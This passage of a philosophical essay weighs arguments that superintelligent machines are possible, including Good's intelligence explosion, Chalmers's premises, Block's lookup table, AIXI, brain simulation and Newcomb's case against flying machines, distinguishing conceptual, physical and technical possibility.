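Some people read Good's paragraph in the way that Chiang objects to. A Gizmodo article calls it "a simple and elegant proof". If the paragraph proves anything, it proves a conditional statement about what would happen if an ultraintelligent machine existed. Such a statement can be true even if the machine never exists. For example, no bottle could hold a liquid that dissolved everything, but that gives nobody a reason to expect such a liquid. Chiang's comparison is the right reply to anyone who treats Good's definition as evidence that people can build the machine.

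It is weaker against Good. An ontological argument for his machine would have to go something like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. A machine that does not exist cannot surpass anybody.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine exists.

Good does not define his machine into existence. His paragraph has no counterpart to the step by which Anselm tried to get from the idea of a being to its real existence. If it did, Kant's answer to Anselm would refute it, because one can reject the machine together with everything in its definition without contradiction.

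The two arguments also reach different kinds of conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm*, every version of the ontological argument tries to show that denying God's existence is self-contradictory. Good thought his machine was more probable than not, so someone who replied that nobody would ever build it might be mistaken but would not be contradicting himself. Good seems to have treated God's existence as a matter of probability too. He was a Bayesian statistician, who revised his degrees of belief as evidence came in, and the Gizmodo article reports that he gave God's existence a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new evidence.

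Chiang is still partly right that Good's argument depends on its definition, which requires an ultraintelligent machine to far surpass every human at all intellectual activities. Suppose that a company builds a machine that far surpasses every human at mathematics, law and medicine but designs machines no better than a competent engineer does. By Good's definition, it isn't ultraintelligent. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be a superb designer is therefore true by definition, but the same requirement makes it harder to settle whether anyone can build one.

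After a sentence of "could" and "would", Good writes that the first ultraintelligent machine "is" the last invention that people need ever make, as if one were on its way. The paper's opening sentence also takes for granted that people can build such a machine, since it says that human survival depends on building one early. The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby had been more careful a decade before. His *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) says that machines with intellectual powers beyond those of the human brain are possible "in the sense that their building can start today". He may have been wrong, but he was claiming technical feasibility, which a sceptic could challenge by asking to see the design.

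### A parody of Good's step

Gaunilo tested Anselm's argument by putting an island in God's place. The same can be done with step 3 of Good's.

Let an ultrateacher be a teacher who far surpasses every other human in all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so an ultrateacher could train even better teachers. There would then unquestionably be a teaching explosion, which would leave today's teachers far behind.

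Few people would expect one brilliant teacher to set this off, and an example shows why. Suppose the best ordinary teacher scores 100 for teaching ability, and the best ordinary training also produces teachers who score 100. The ultrateacher scores 200, and the teachers she trains score 150. She is far better than anyone else at teaching and at training teachers, as the definition requires. But her pupils are worse teachers than she is, and if their own pupils are worse again, the advantage disappears within a few generations.

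The mistake comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "even better". The ultrateacher can train teachers better than any that ordinary people can train, but the explosion requires her to train teachers better than herself. Step 3, as Good wrote it, has the same ambiguity, so it doesn't follow from his definition.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplies what is missing. He reasons that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design a more intelligent machine than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first of these machines, it is one of the machines that humans can design, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

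This also shows where the parody fails. It depends on the ultrateacher owing her ability to natural talent that no training can reproduce, whereas an ultraintelligent machine would presumably owe its ability to its designers. If ordinary teachers had trained her up to 200, then the best ordinary training would produce at least a 200. Since she is better than ordinary people at training teachers, she could produce someone above 200, and my figure of 150 would be impossible. Defenders of Anselm looked for a similar difference between God and islands, but Good's defenders have a better one.

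But the repair depends on who designed the machine. Good compares the machine with any one human, however clever. Its designer would almost certainly be an organisation with thousands of employees, a large budget and access to everything earlier engineers had published. A machine could be far better at design than each of those employees and still not match what they did together. For Chalmers's reasoning to work, the machine must surpass the whole organisation, using comparable resources. Running many copies of it might be enough, but the definition doesn't establish that anyone could afford to do so.

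### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers broke Good's argument into separate steps so that people could say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The shortest form of his argument has two premises. The first is that there will be AI+, and the second is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Good's paragraph supports only the second premise, and Chalmers says the first "needs independent support".

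He therefore splits the argument further.

1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is also qualified by "absent defeaters". Defeaters are disasters, a lack of motivation, active prevention and anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent an explosion as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

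The equivalence premise is a claim about what can be built, and no definition of AI supports it. Chalmers defends it by appealing to evolution and to the possibility of simulating a brain. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, though he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

In support of extension, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method that they can easily improve. Some methods don't allow this. Biological reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Beyond a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation more intelligent either. Machine learning is more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. This is a reasonable expectation about a known technique, and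 experiments can test it.

Good's paragraph was about the amplification step, which Chalmers turns into a proof by induction. He starts with the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator and that creator. He then supposes that each system creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same gap. If the gap is a fixed ratio, the sequence will eventually pass any given level. With a gain of 10% per generation, for example, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

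Chalmers calls the assumption that the gains keep up the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example, the thesis would fail if a 10% gain led to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the halving continued, every machine would design one better than itself, as Good said it could, but none would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting machine. An endless series of improvements could therefore occur without an intelligence explosion, so Good was not justified in writing that one would "unquestionably" follow.

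Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he doubts that they would prevent one. He points out that Alan Turing's modest advantage over an average person seems to have been enough for him to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that small differences in ability can matter enormously, but not that they keep mattering as much at each later stage, when the easier discoveries have been made. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, acknowledges that many people now question Good's "unquestionably". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence as an open problem.

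The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. Writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, he complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them by how intelligent a system is, but some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that one can measure across humans and machines.

Chalmers answers that too, by restating the argument for any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. For example, if people can create systems that program better than they do, and if programming ability amplifies itself, then it will explode unless something prevents it, and so will any other ability that rises with it, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. He says it is an open question whether the abilities people care about would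 rise with it.

This version doesn't mention ultraintelligent machines. It doesn't require any system to surpass humans at everything, and it doesn't rely on a definition to guarantee that a system will be good at design. Chiang's complaint about definitions therefore doesn't apply, but each premise still needs the justification he demands, because it is a claim about what people and machines can do.

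### Replies to Chiang

Two replies to Chiang appeared on personal websites, and neither discusses the comparison with Anselm. One is *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* by cowtrix, who claims to know more about AI than the average reader but does not claim to be an expert. According to cowtrix, every AI researcher would reject measuring intelligence by a single number. This is an exaggeration, because *From AGI to ASI* places all agents on one scale.

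cowtrix also argues that if a person with an IQ of 300 cannot raise someone to 350, a rise to 301 is easier to imagine, and 50 such steps would cover the distance. This assumes that each step is as large as the one before. If the gains were one point, then half a point, then a quarter, the total would never reach two points. The reply is stronger where it appeals to experience: developers have improved AI systems by adding computing power, without understanding the networks that result. That is evidence for something like Chalmers's extension premise.

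de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, a post from April 2021 on a fiction writer's blog, agrees with most of what Chiang says. It objects to his picture of a program that improves itself in isolation, because AI systems draw constantly on what people produce, and researchers and AI systems make improvements together. De Vries also describes living people as more than eight billion "proofs of concept" for consciousness, which he considers the main ingredient of AGI. Whatever the merits of that view, it does appeal to something outside the definition of the machine, as an argument for feasibility has to.

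A post at Econlib, an economics website, comes closest to Chiang's objection, though its subject is a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Its author grants that people can imagine someone so smart that he can make himself smarter, and then smarter still, but replies that "observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination". This works better as advice about where to look for evidence than as a rule against arguing from things nobody has observed. People can observe brains, existing AI systems and the rate at which those systems improve, and learn things from them that they could not learn by imagining a superintelligence. But a rule against arguing from the unobserved would have ruled out any argument that an aeroplane was possible until one had flown.

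## From conceivable to physically possible to affordable

Most people can imagine a superintelligent machine without noticing a contradiction. A contradiction would mean that the machine could never be built, just as nobody can build a machine that is heavier than itself. But logic can only rule possibilities out, as the blog post *Pseudo-possibility* (2006) points out. For example, our concepts alone don't exclude water that isn't H2O, but the nature of water may. Similarly, the laws of physics or the cost might rule out a machine whose description contains no contradiction.

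### Transparent iron

In 1998 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that to imagine a three-inch-thick sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light, a person would need to work at the level of detail physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity. In a passage quoted in Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri's *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, he pictures a Nobel Prize winner who thanks everyone for supporting his long quest for transparent iron, then shows a cheering crowd something that looks like a chunk of glass. Van Inwagen says this scene doesn't contain transparent iron, because nothing in it determines what the chunk is.

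The scene leaves out why iron is opaque. Some of the electrons in a metal move freely among the atoms, and they reflect or absorb visible light within a tiny depth. Light does get through a film of iron a few millionths of a millimetre thick, so the three-inch thickness matters. The same electrons carry electric current and help to hold the metal together. Letting the light through would require changing how these electrons behave, and the resulting material might not be iron.

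Van Inwagen was drawing on a 1972 paper by Seddon. *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* (2021) reconstructs Seddon's argument with a different example, an iron bar that floats in water. Iron is nearly eight times as dense as water. To make a solid bar float, one would have to use lighter atoms, which would not be iron, or move the iron atoms about twice as far apart, which would destroy the crystal structure that gives iron its properties. The post concludes that floating iron bars are impossible. Fischer and Leon, in *The Modal-Knowno Problem*, are more careful. They say such problems don't prove the bar impossible, since we may have overlooked something. But the problems cancel the support that imagining the bar seemed to give, until someone has a reason to think they can be solved.

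Fischer and Leon also use the example of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted it. We can easily imagine scientists at a computer celebrating the discovery of a counterexample, or disappointed that they can't find one. Neither scene contains an actual counterexample, so neither is evidence about the conjecture. Films about superintelligent computers are no better as evidence, because a screenwriter only has to write the computer's clever remarks, not explain how it produces them.

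A defender of transparent iron might suppose that the laws of nature are different. Van Inwagen, in a passage quoted in the Finnish paper *Empiiriset elementit modaaliepistemologiassa*, says that perhaps the imaginer may vary such things as Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Fischer and Leon reply that one would then need a reason to think that the laws could be different and that iron could exist under the new ones. This debate doesn't help an engineer, who has to work with the actual laws.

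Van Inwagen concluded that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left, but can't know by imagination whether things remote from ordinary life are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007), he compares this with eyesight, which is less reliable the further away an object is. He recommends withholding judgement about whether such remote things are possible, rather than calling them impossible.

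In *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete*, the philosopher Heimir Geirsson replied that this standard would also rule out ordinary knowledge. Everyone would agree that there could be a record player with no background noise, but hardly anyone could describe the technology. Nobody could list where every molecule in the table would be if it stood two feet to the left, either. If people may ignore those details, van Inwagen needs to explain why they may not ignore the physics of iron.

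Geirsson is right that nobody needs to imagine every detail. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* proposes using analogies with familiar cases to decide which details to leave out. People have moved many tables without molecular details ever getting in the way, so they can ignore those details when imagining moving another. They have no similar experience with transparent iron to show which details they can ignore. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, who reject van Inwagen's main argument, still defend a weaker thesis that they think supports his advice about method.

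For machines, this means that a slightly faster version of an existing program is almost certainly possible, but the claim that a machine could far surpass everyone at everything needs another kind of evidence. The comparison with iron is misleading in one respect, because transparent iron has to be iron, while a machine defined by what it does can be made of anything and work in any way. Similarly, someone who only wants a strong transparent sheet can use toughened glass. An obstacle to one design may therefore not be an obstacle to another.

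### A table of every conversation

Physics is easier to apply once someone has described a design. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. The machine looks up its replies in an enormous table.

Block's programmers list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which the machine's side makes sense. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse sensibly for an hour.

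The description contains no contradiction and the list is finite, but the list is far too long to store. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of different strings of 100 words, about half a minute of talk, is (10^4)^100, or 10^400. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten words are plausible at each place, 10^100 strings remain. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 10^20 strings.

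Block anticipated the objection and put the number of strings for an hour's test at 10^1500. He suggested some ways to reduce the number. One is to hold the test in Basic English, which has 850 words, but that only reduces the 10^400 strings to about 10^293. Another is to store the conversations as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's words multiply the possibilities. If the judge types half the words and ten are plausible at each place, a conversation of 100 words needs 10^50 branches instead of 10^100. At 200 words, however, the number is back to 10^100, so the tree extends the test by only half a minute.

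Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation such a machine could ever sustain. He assumed a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, as though the speaker were always choosing among 32 equally likely words. That comes to 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations lasting T seconds is 2^(16.7T). If each one takes up a single bit of storage, a store of N bits is full when

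T = log₂(N) / 16.7.

Shieber then imagined storing one bit in every Planck volume of a sphere with a radius of nearly seven billion light years, his estimate of the size of the universe. A Planck volume is a cube about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres on each side, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. This storage would be enough for conversations of up to 36.6 seconds. A radius ten times larger would provide a thousand times as much storage but add only 0.6 seconds.

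Most of that store would also be useless, because no signal travels faster than light and data from the far side would take billions of years to reach the machine. When Shieber allowed for this, the limit fell to about 27 seconds, whatever the size of the universe. For a store one mile in radius that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit was under six seconds.

None of this refutes Block, who says his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He wanted to show that intelligence can't just mean the capacity to give sensible replies, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is conceptually possible. But anyone who talks to a real machine for ten minutes can be sure that it isn't looking up whole conversations in a table.

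The calculation doesn't show that machines cannot converse, either, only that storing every conversation is a bad way to make them do it. Language models can keep up a conversation for hours, and many fit on a single disk drive.

### An optimal agent that never gets to act

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent called AIXI in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). AIXI is precisely defined and makes the best possible choices by a stated mathematical standard.

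At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward from its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count more, but complicated ones still count. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward under this weighting.

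AIXI is not computable, although its definition is free of contradiction. No computer, however fast, can consider the infinitely many programs that the definition requires. Some of those programs also run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify them.

Hutter also designed a version that is computable. It considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each of them at most a time t per step. (Each program must come with a proof that it doesn't overrate its own prospects, and the search for proofs adds a large set-up cost.) The agent runs all the programs and uses the best output. Since there are about 2^l programs, each step takes a time proportional to

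t × 2^l.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter writes that one can "realistically hope to construct" an agent that takes time c × t per step, for some constant c. He uses "construct" in its mathematical sense, and c is 2^l.

If l is 1,000, then 2^l is about 10^301. A thousand bits is very short for a program, equivalent to 125 characters of text. Suppose that every one of the 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that finished 10^43 programs a second, and that all of them had been running since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago. By now they would have finished about 4 × 10^140 programs, a negligible fraction of the agent's first step.

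Faster computers barely help, because each extra bit of program length doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could search programs only ten bits longer. AIXI is valuable to theorists because it precisely defines an agent that does as well as possible in an unknown environment. That supports the claim that such an agent is conceivable, but it gives no reason to think anyone can build one. A practical agent needs a way to find good programs without trying them all.

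### Networks that exist on paper

Today's language models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights with a training procedure that adjusts them little by little to reduce the network's errors on examples. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published results now known as the universal approximation theorem. People sometimes cite it as proof that a neural network can do anything a person can.

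The theorem is about continuous functions, in which a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Take any such function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error ε above zero. Then there is a network g, with a single layer of units between its input and its output, such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the set.

If intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what a person perceives to what she does, then some neural network can approximate it to any desired accuracy. The only requirement is that the response of the network's units to their inputs not be a polynomial.

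The theorem establishes only that the right weights exist. As Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith correctly object in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, it doesn't establish whether training on a finite number of examples will ever find them.

The theorem also sets no limit on the number of units. For a function with 100 inputs, dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 10^100 patches. If the function's behaviour in one patch is no guide to its behaviour in the next, the network needs about as many weights as there are patches, becoming another version of Block's table. Networks of a practical size can succeed only because the functions people care about have patterns that carry over between cases.

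Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded sets of inputs, whereas the real world is open and keeps changing. This is less damaging than it sounds, because messages of limited length form a bounded set, and a developer can include the date or yesterday's events in the input if the right answer depends on them. Their deeper point, that there may be no stable function to learn, is part of their argument that AGI is impossible.

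The theorem was already true in 1989, when neural networks could do very little, so it can't explain why they can now write computer programs. Evidence that training finds useful weights has to come from trained networks.

### "No known law forbids it"

People who think superintelligence is possible often say that no known law of physics forbids it. This may be true, but how much it supports their view depends on how carefully anyone has checked. No law of physics is specifically about look-up tables, so before somebody did the calculation that ruled out Block's machine, a person could have said that no known law forbade it, and most listeners would have agreed.

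Block himself used an argument of this kind, relying on a gap in what physicists knew. In reply to the objection that his table would not fit into the universe, he wrote that "nothing in contemporary physics prohibits" infinitely divisible matter, which could hold any amount of information in a volume the size of a human head. *Van Inwagen's Nod to John Seddon* argues that when a theory is too undeveloped to settle whether something is possible, we should conclude that we don't know. Later calculations count against Block's suggestion. Shieber notes that, according to work in quantum gravity, the information in a region is limited by its surface area instead of its volume, which would cut Shieber's estimate from about 27 seconds to about 18.

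The claim that a machine is physically possible is more informative when the machine's description includes quantities, such as how much it must store and how fast it must respond, and someone has checked them against the known limits. "A machine that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field" includes no quantities to check, and it would be surprising if a law of physics forbade something so loosely described. Even a successful check would not show that anyone knows how to build the machine or could pay for it.

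### Simulating a brain

One argument is meant to derive the possibility of AGI from a general principle of physics, rather than only noting that no law forbids it. It starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in the 1930s. The thesis is that an idealised computer, called a Turing machine, can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. The thesis covers only such procedures, and brains may not work by following them.

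In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It holds that a universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch introduced the universal quantum computer, which he thought could. Landgrebe and Smith's version of the argument then has three steps.

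1. The human brain is a finitely realisable physical system.
2. The laws of physics determine how it changes. In quantum mechanics, one finds the state of a closed system after a time t by applying U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) to its starting state. H is the Hamiltonian, which represents the system's energy, and ħ is a constant of nature.
3. By the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change as accurately as anyone likes.

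If this argument works, no law of nature prevents a computer from doing what a brain does. Someone who believes superintelligence is possible needs a further argument to show that a computer could do better than a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith first object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of them suited to artificial or idealised settings. These are good reasons not to treat the argument as a proof, but weaker reasons to think its conclusion is false, because an incomplete model of a brain isn't evidence that the brain does something no computer could simulate. Landgrebe and Smith don't claim that the mind is more than physical.

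Their second objection is that the argument takes the Hamiltonian and the starting state for granted. For a brain, that means the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and of the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has the equations or any way to measure the starting state. Storing one byte per particle would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives, and a full quantum description would need vastly more.

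This rules out any realistic plan to copy a brain particle by particle, but it doesn't show that such a copy is physically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that simulation may be possible in principle even if nobody can obtain the model in practice. Their objection is to technical feasibility, so someone who uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch argument only to defend physical possibility can accept it.

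An exact simulation of a brain would not need to predict everything around it to act intelligently, because a brain doesn't either. Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that such a simulation would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open, changing environment. But they also say that human brains respond well to unpredictable events without preparation, and an exact simulation that received the same signals would respond in the same way. Block described a computer that calculates how all the particles in a person's body respond to whatever reaches the senses. It could control a robot that behaves exactly as the person would in any situation, including new ones. Block thought that it would still not be intelligent, but this matters only if the claim is about more than behaviour.

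The most common reply to the practical difficulty is that engineers don't have to copy a brain. Developers built language models, for example, without a particle-level description of anyone's brain. A simulation of neurons would take much less computing power than a simulation of particles, although estimates of the amount needed vary widely. Engineers may not need to imitate neurons either. Block argued that it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent just because their heads process information differently from ours. He expected that if people ever made an intelligent machine, they would do it by building in ways of learning and solving problems.

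This is a good answer to Landgrebe and Smith's second objection, but it limits what brain simulation can show. If the machine will not be a simulated brain, the fact that a computer could simulate a brain doesn't show that this machine will work. It shows at most that one very expensive design would work. Evidence that a cheaper design would work has to come from the cheaper designs themselves. Landgrebe and Smith think that no design will succeed, because mathematics can't adequately model the complex systems that produce intelligence. That argument has to be judged separately.

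### Checking the grade and the price

When someone says that a machine is possible, a reader can ask whether the evidence supports conceptual, physical or technical possibility. The reader can then ask how much time, memory and energy the machine would need at the size the claim requires, and how fast those requirements grow. If they double every time the task gets slightly bigger, as they do for the bounded version of AIXI, faster computers will not make the design practical.

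In principle, a machine could play perfect chess by looking up the best move in every position. Chess is a finite game, so perfect play exists mathematically. The game has very roughly 10^45 legal positions.

- **Memory:** if engineers could store each position in one atom of silicon, the store would weigh about 5 × 10^19 kilograms, a little under a thousandth of the mass of the Moon.
- **Time:** a computer that worked out 10^18 positions a second would take 10^27 seconds to fill the store, more than two billion times the age of the universe.
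- **Energy:** at room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Erasing just one bit for each position would use as much energy as humanity now uses in about 5,000 years.

These figures don't show that the chess table is physically impossible. With enough matter, parallel computers and time, someone might build it. But nobody could gather those resources, so it isn't technically feasible.

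A machine that only has to beat every human needs to examine just a tiny fraction of the possible chess positions, and programs that do this run on a phone.

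## What brains and birds show about machines

We know without calculation that the laws of physics allow anything that already exists. Human brains exist, so many people infer that engineers can build an intelligent machine. This is an existence proof from nature, the inference that engineers can reproduce a function because a natural thing already performs it. The full argument has five steps.

1. Human brains are intelligent.
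2. Human brains are physical things.
3. So a physical thing can be intelligent.
4. Engineers can in time build whatever the laws of physics allow.
5. So engineers can in time build an intelligent machine.

The first three steps are secure. Step 1 is hard to deny because most definitions of AGI take human ability as their standard. Someone who believes that thinking is done by an immaterial soul will reject step 2, but even Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, don't reject it. Step 3 follows from the first two. This argument provides much better support than the remark that no known law forbids intelligence.

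Step 4 is false as it stands, because the laws of physics allow the Moon but engineers can't build another one. A defender needs a narrower claim, which facts about brains can support. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and consists of common elements. So people have enough matter and energy to make something that does the same job, but they don't know how. The existence of brains doesn't show when they will learn, or whether they will.

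Step 5 also replaces "physical thing" with "machine". If intelligence depended on some property of living cells that electronics can't reproduce, steps 1 to 3 would still be true, but no computer could be intelligent. The Church–Turing–Deutsch argument, that a computer could simulate a brain, is meant to rule out this possibility.

Even if every step were sound, the conclusion would cover only human-level ability, because nature contains no superintelligence. Engineers could run a human-level machine faster or make many copies of it, but *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012) sets a stricter standard. It requires a machine that goes beyond humans to have a cognitive sophistication that can't be reached just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. It would be surprising if the human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on food, were the most intelligent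 thing that physics allows. That is a separate argument, though, because no existing brain is an example of the greater intelligence it predicts.

### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI to heavier-than-air flight. Moravec wrote that birds, bats and insects had clearly shown such flight was possible before people mastered it. The comparison is useful because a capable scientist considered the argument from birds just before the first aeroplane flew, and rejected it.

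Simon Newcomb, one of the leading American astronomers of his time, wrote "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine." Today in Science History dates the essay to 22 October 1903, two weeks after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River. Newcomb included a version of it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He first gives the optimists' argument that a little bird flies with ease while knowing nothing of natural law, and that people, who have outdone the other animals in so many ways, will surely outdo the bird too. He replies that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly."

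Newcomb's reason is that a flying machine has to carry a pilot, while a bird is controlled by its own brain and nervous system. The pilot adds 150 pounds of dead weight and is heavier than any bird that flies. Engineers also had only "crude and clumsy" substitutes for a bird's muscles, such as steam engines and electric batteries.

Newcomb's most fundamental objection concerned size. Suppose an inventor makes a flying machine small enough to fit in a watch-case, and it can carry a button. He then builds another on the same model, twice as long, wide and thick. It weighs 2³ = 8 times as much, but its wings have only 2² = 4 times the area, so each square inch of wing has to support twice the weight. Every further doubling in size doubles this load again, and Newcomb doubted that any machine large enough to carry a man could stay up. Flying animals seemed to support his argument, since most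 are small insects and the largest is the condor, which reportedly struggles to take off after a large meal.

The law is correct, and a sparrow scaled up to the size of a horse would not fly. Newcomb was also right that a bird doesn't prove that a machine can carry a person. But the law applies only to machines of the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could avoid the problem by switching to a design that amounted to many small machines joined together. Newcomb granted this and asked how anyone would combine the machines' forces.

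He also left speed out of the calculation. The lift on a wing is

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the wing's area, V is its speed through the air, C depends on its shape and angle, and k is a constant that depends on the air. If the machine doubles in size, S is four times as large, so V² has only to double for the lift to rise eightfold. The larger machine has to fly about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed helps, since he says elsewhere in the essay that a flat surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet per second.

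Flying faster takes more power. If drag stays in proportion to weight, the larger machine needs about 11 times the power (8 × 1.41) from an engine that weighs eight times as much. So the law makes large flying machines harder to build, but it also gives a power requirement that an engine can be checked against. Newcomb didn't consider petrol engines, which were quickly becoming lighter for their power, even though Langley's machine had one.

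Newcomb also worried that a pilot who slowed down would begin to fall. He asked how the pilot could ever land, and what would happen if the engine failed. But a pilot can touch the ground while still moving, and a machine whose engine has failed can glide down. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s before he died in a glider crash.

While Newcomb was arguing from general principles, Orville and Wilbur Wright were taking measurements. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published figures predicted. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and used balances to compare the forces on up to 200 small model wings. They found that the accepted value of k, 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), was about 50% too high, and that long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones. Their 1902 glider, designed from these results, made hundreds of controlled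 flights.

They added an engine only after that. The machine of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had 510 square feet of wing. With the corrected k of 0.0033, it needed a C of about 0.5 to fly at 30 miles per hour, which was within the range of the wings they had tested. They calculated that they needed about eight horsepower, and their mechanic built an engine that gave about twelve. On 17 December 1903, eight weeks after Newcomb's essay appeared, the machine flew four times. The longest flight covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

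Newcomb was right that birds prove less than people think, but he went on to make a claim that they don't support. He wrote that it had been demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry men long distances through the air. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a material a hundred times as strong as steel, might change this. To his credit, his claim was precise enough to test. A flight of 852 feet doesn't cover a long distance, but in October 1905 the Wrights flew 24 miles using wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine.

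Birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight broke no law of nature. The Wrights' evidence that they could build a flying machine came from their wind tunnel, gliders and engine.

### Whether evolution found intelligence easily

People who apply the argument from nature to AI usually try to show more than that AI is possible. In a version that Shulman and Bostrom quote, David Chalmers argues that people can probably produce human-level AI before long, because evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles. Chalmers also argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it (copy its workings in a computer) before long, and that the result would be an AI.

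The argument from evolution is that evolution produced intelligence without planning, so the problem should not be too hard for engineers who can think ahead. This assumes that evolution didn't just get lucky. Shulman and Bostrom ask the reader to imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it arises on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who wondered about the question would still be living on one of those planets, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't seem, by itself, to show that it was easy to evolve.

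This selection effect casts doubt only on the inference from "evolution did it" to "it can't be very hard". The first three steps of the existence proof are unaffected, because one brain is enough to prove that brains are possible, however lucky its origin.

How serious the threat is depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

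Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in a suitable class. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and had a one in a hundred chance if it landed tails, so once you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that, since you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and the evidence from the room number cancels this, leaving the probability of heads at 1/2.

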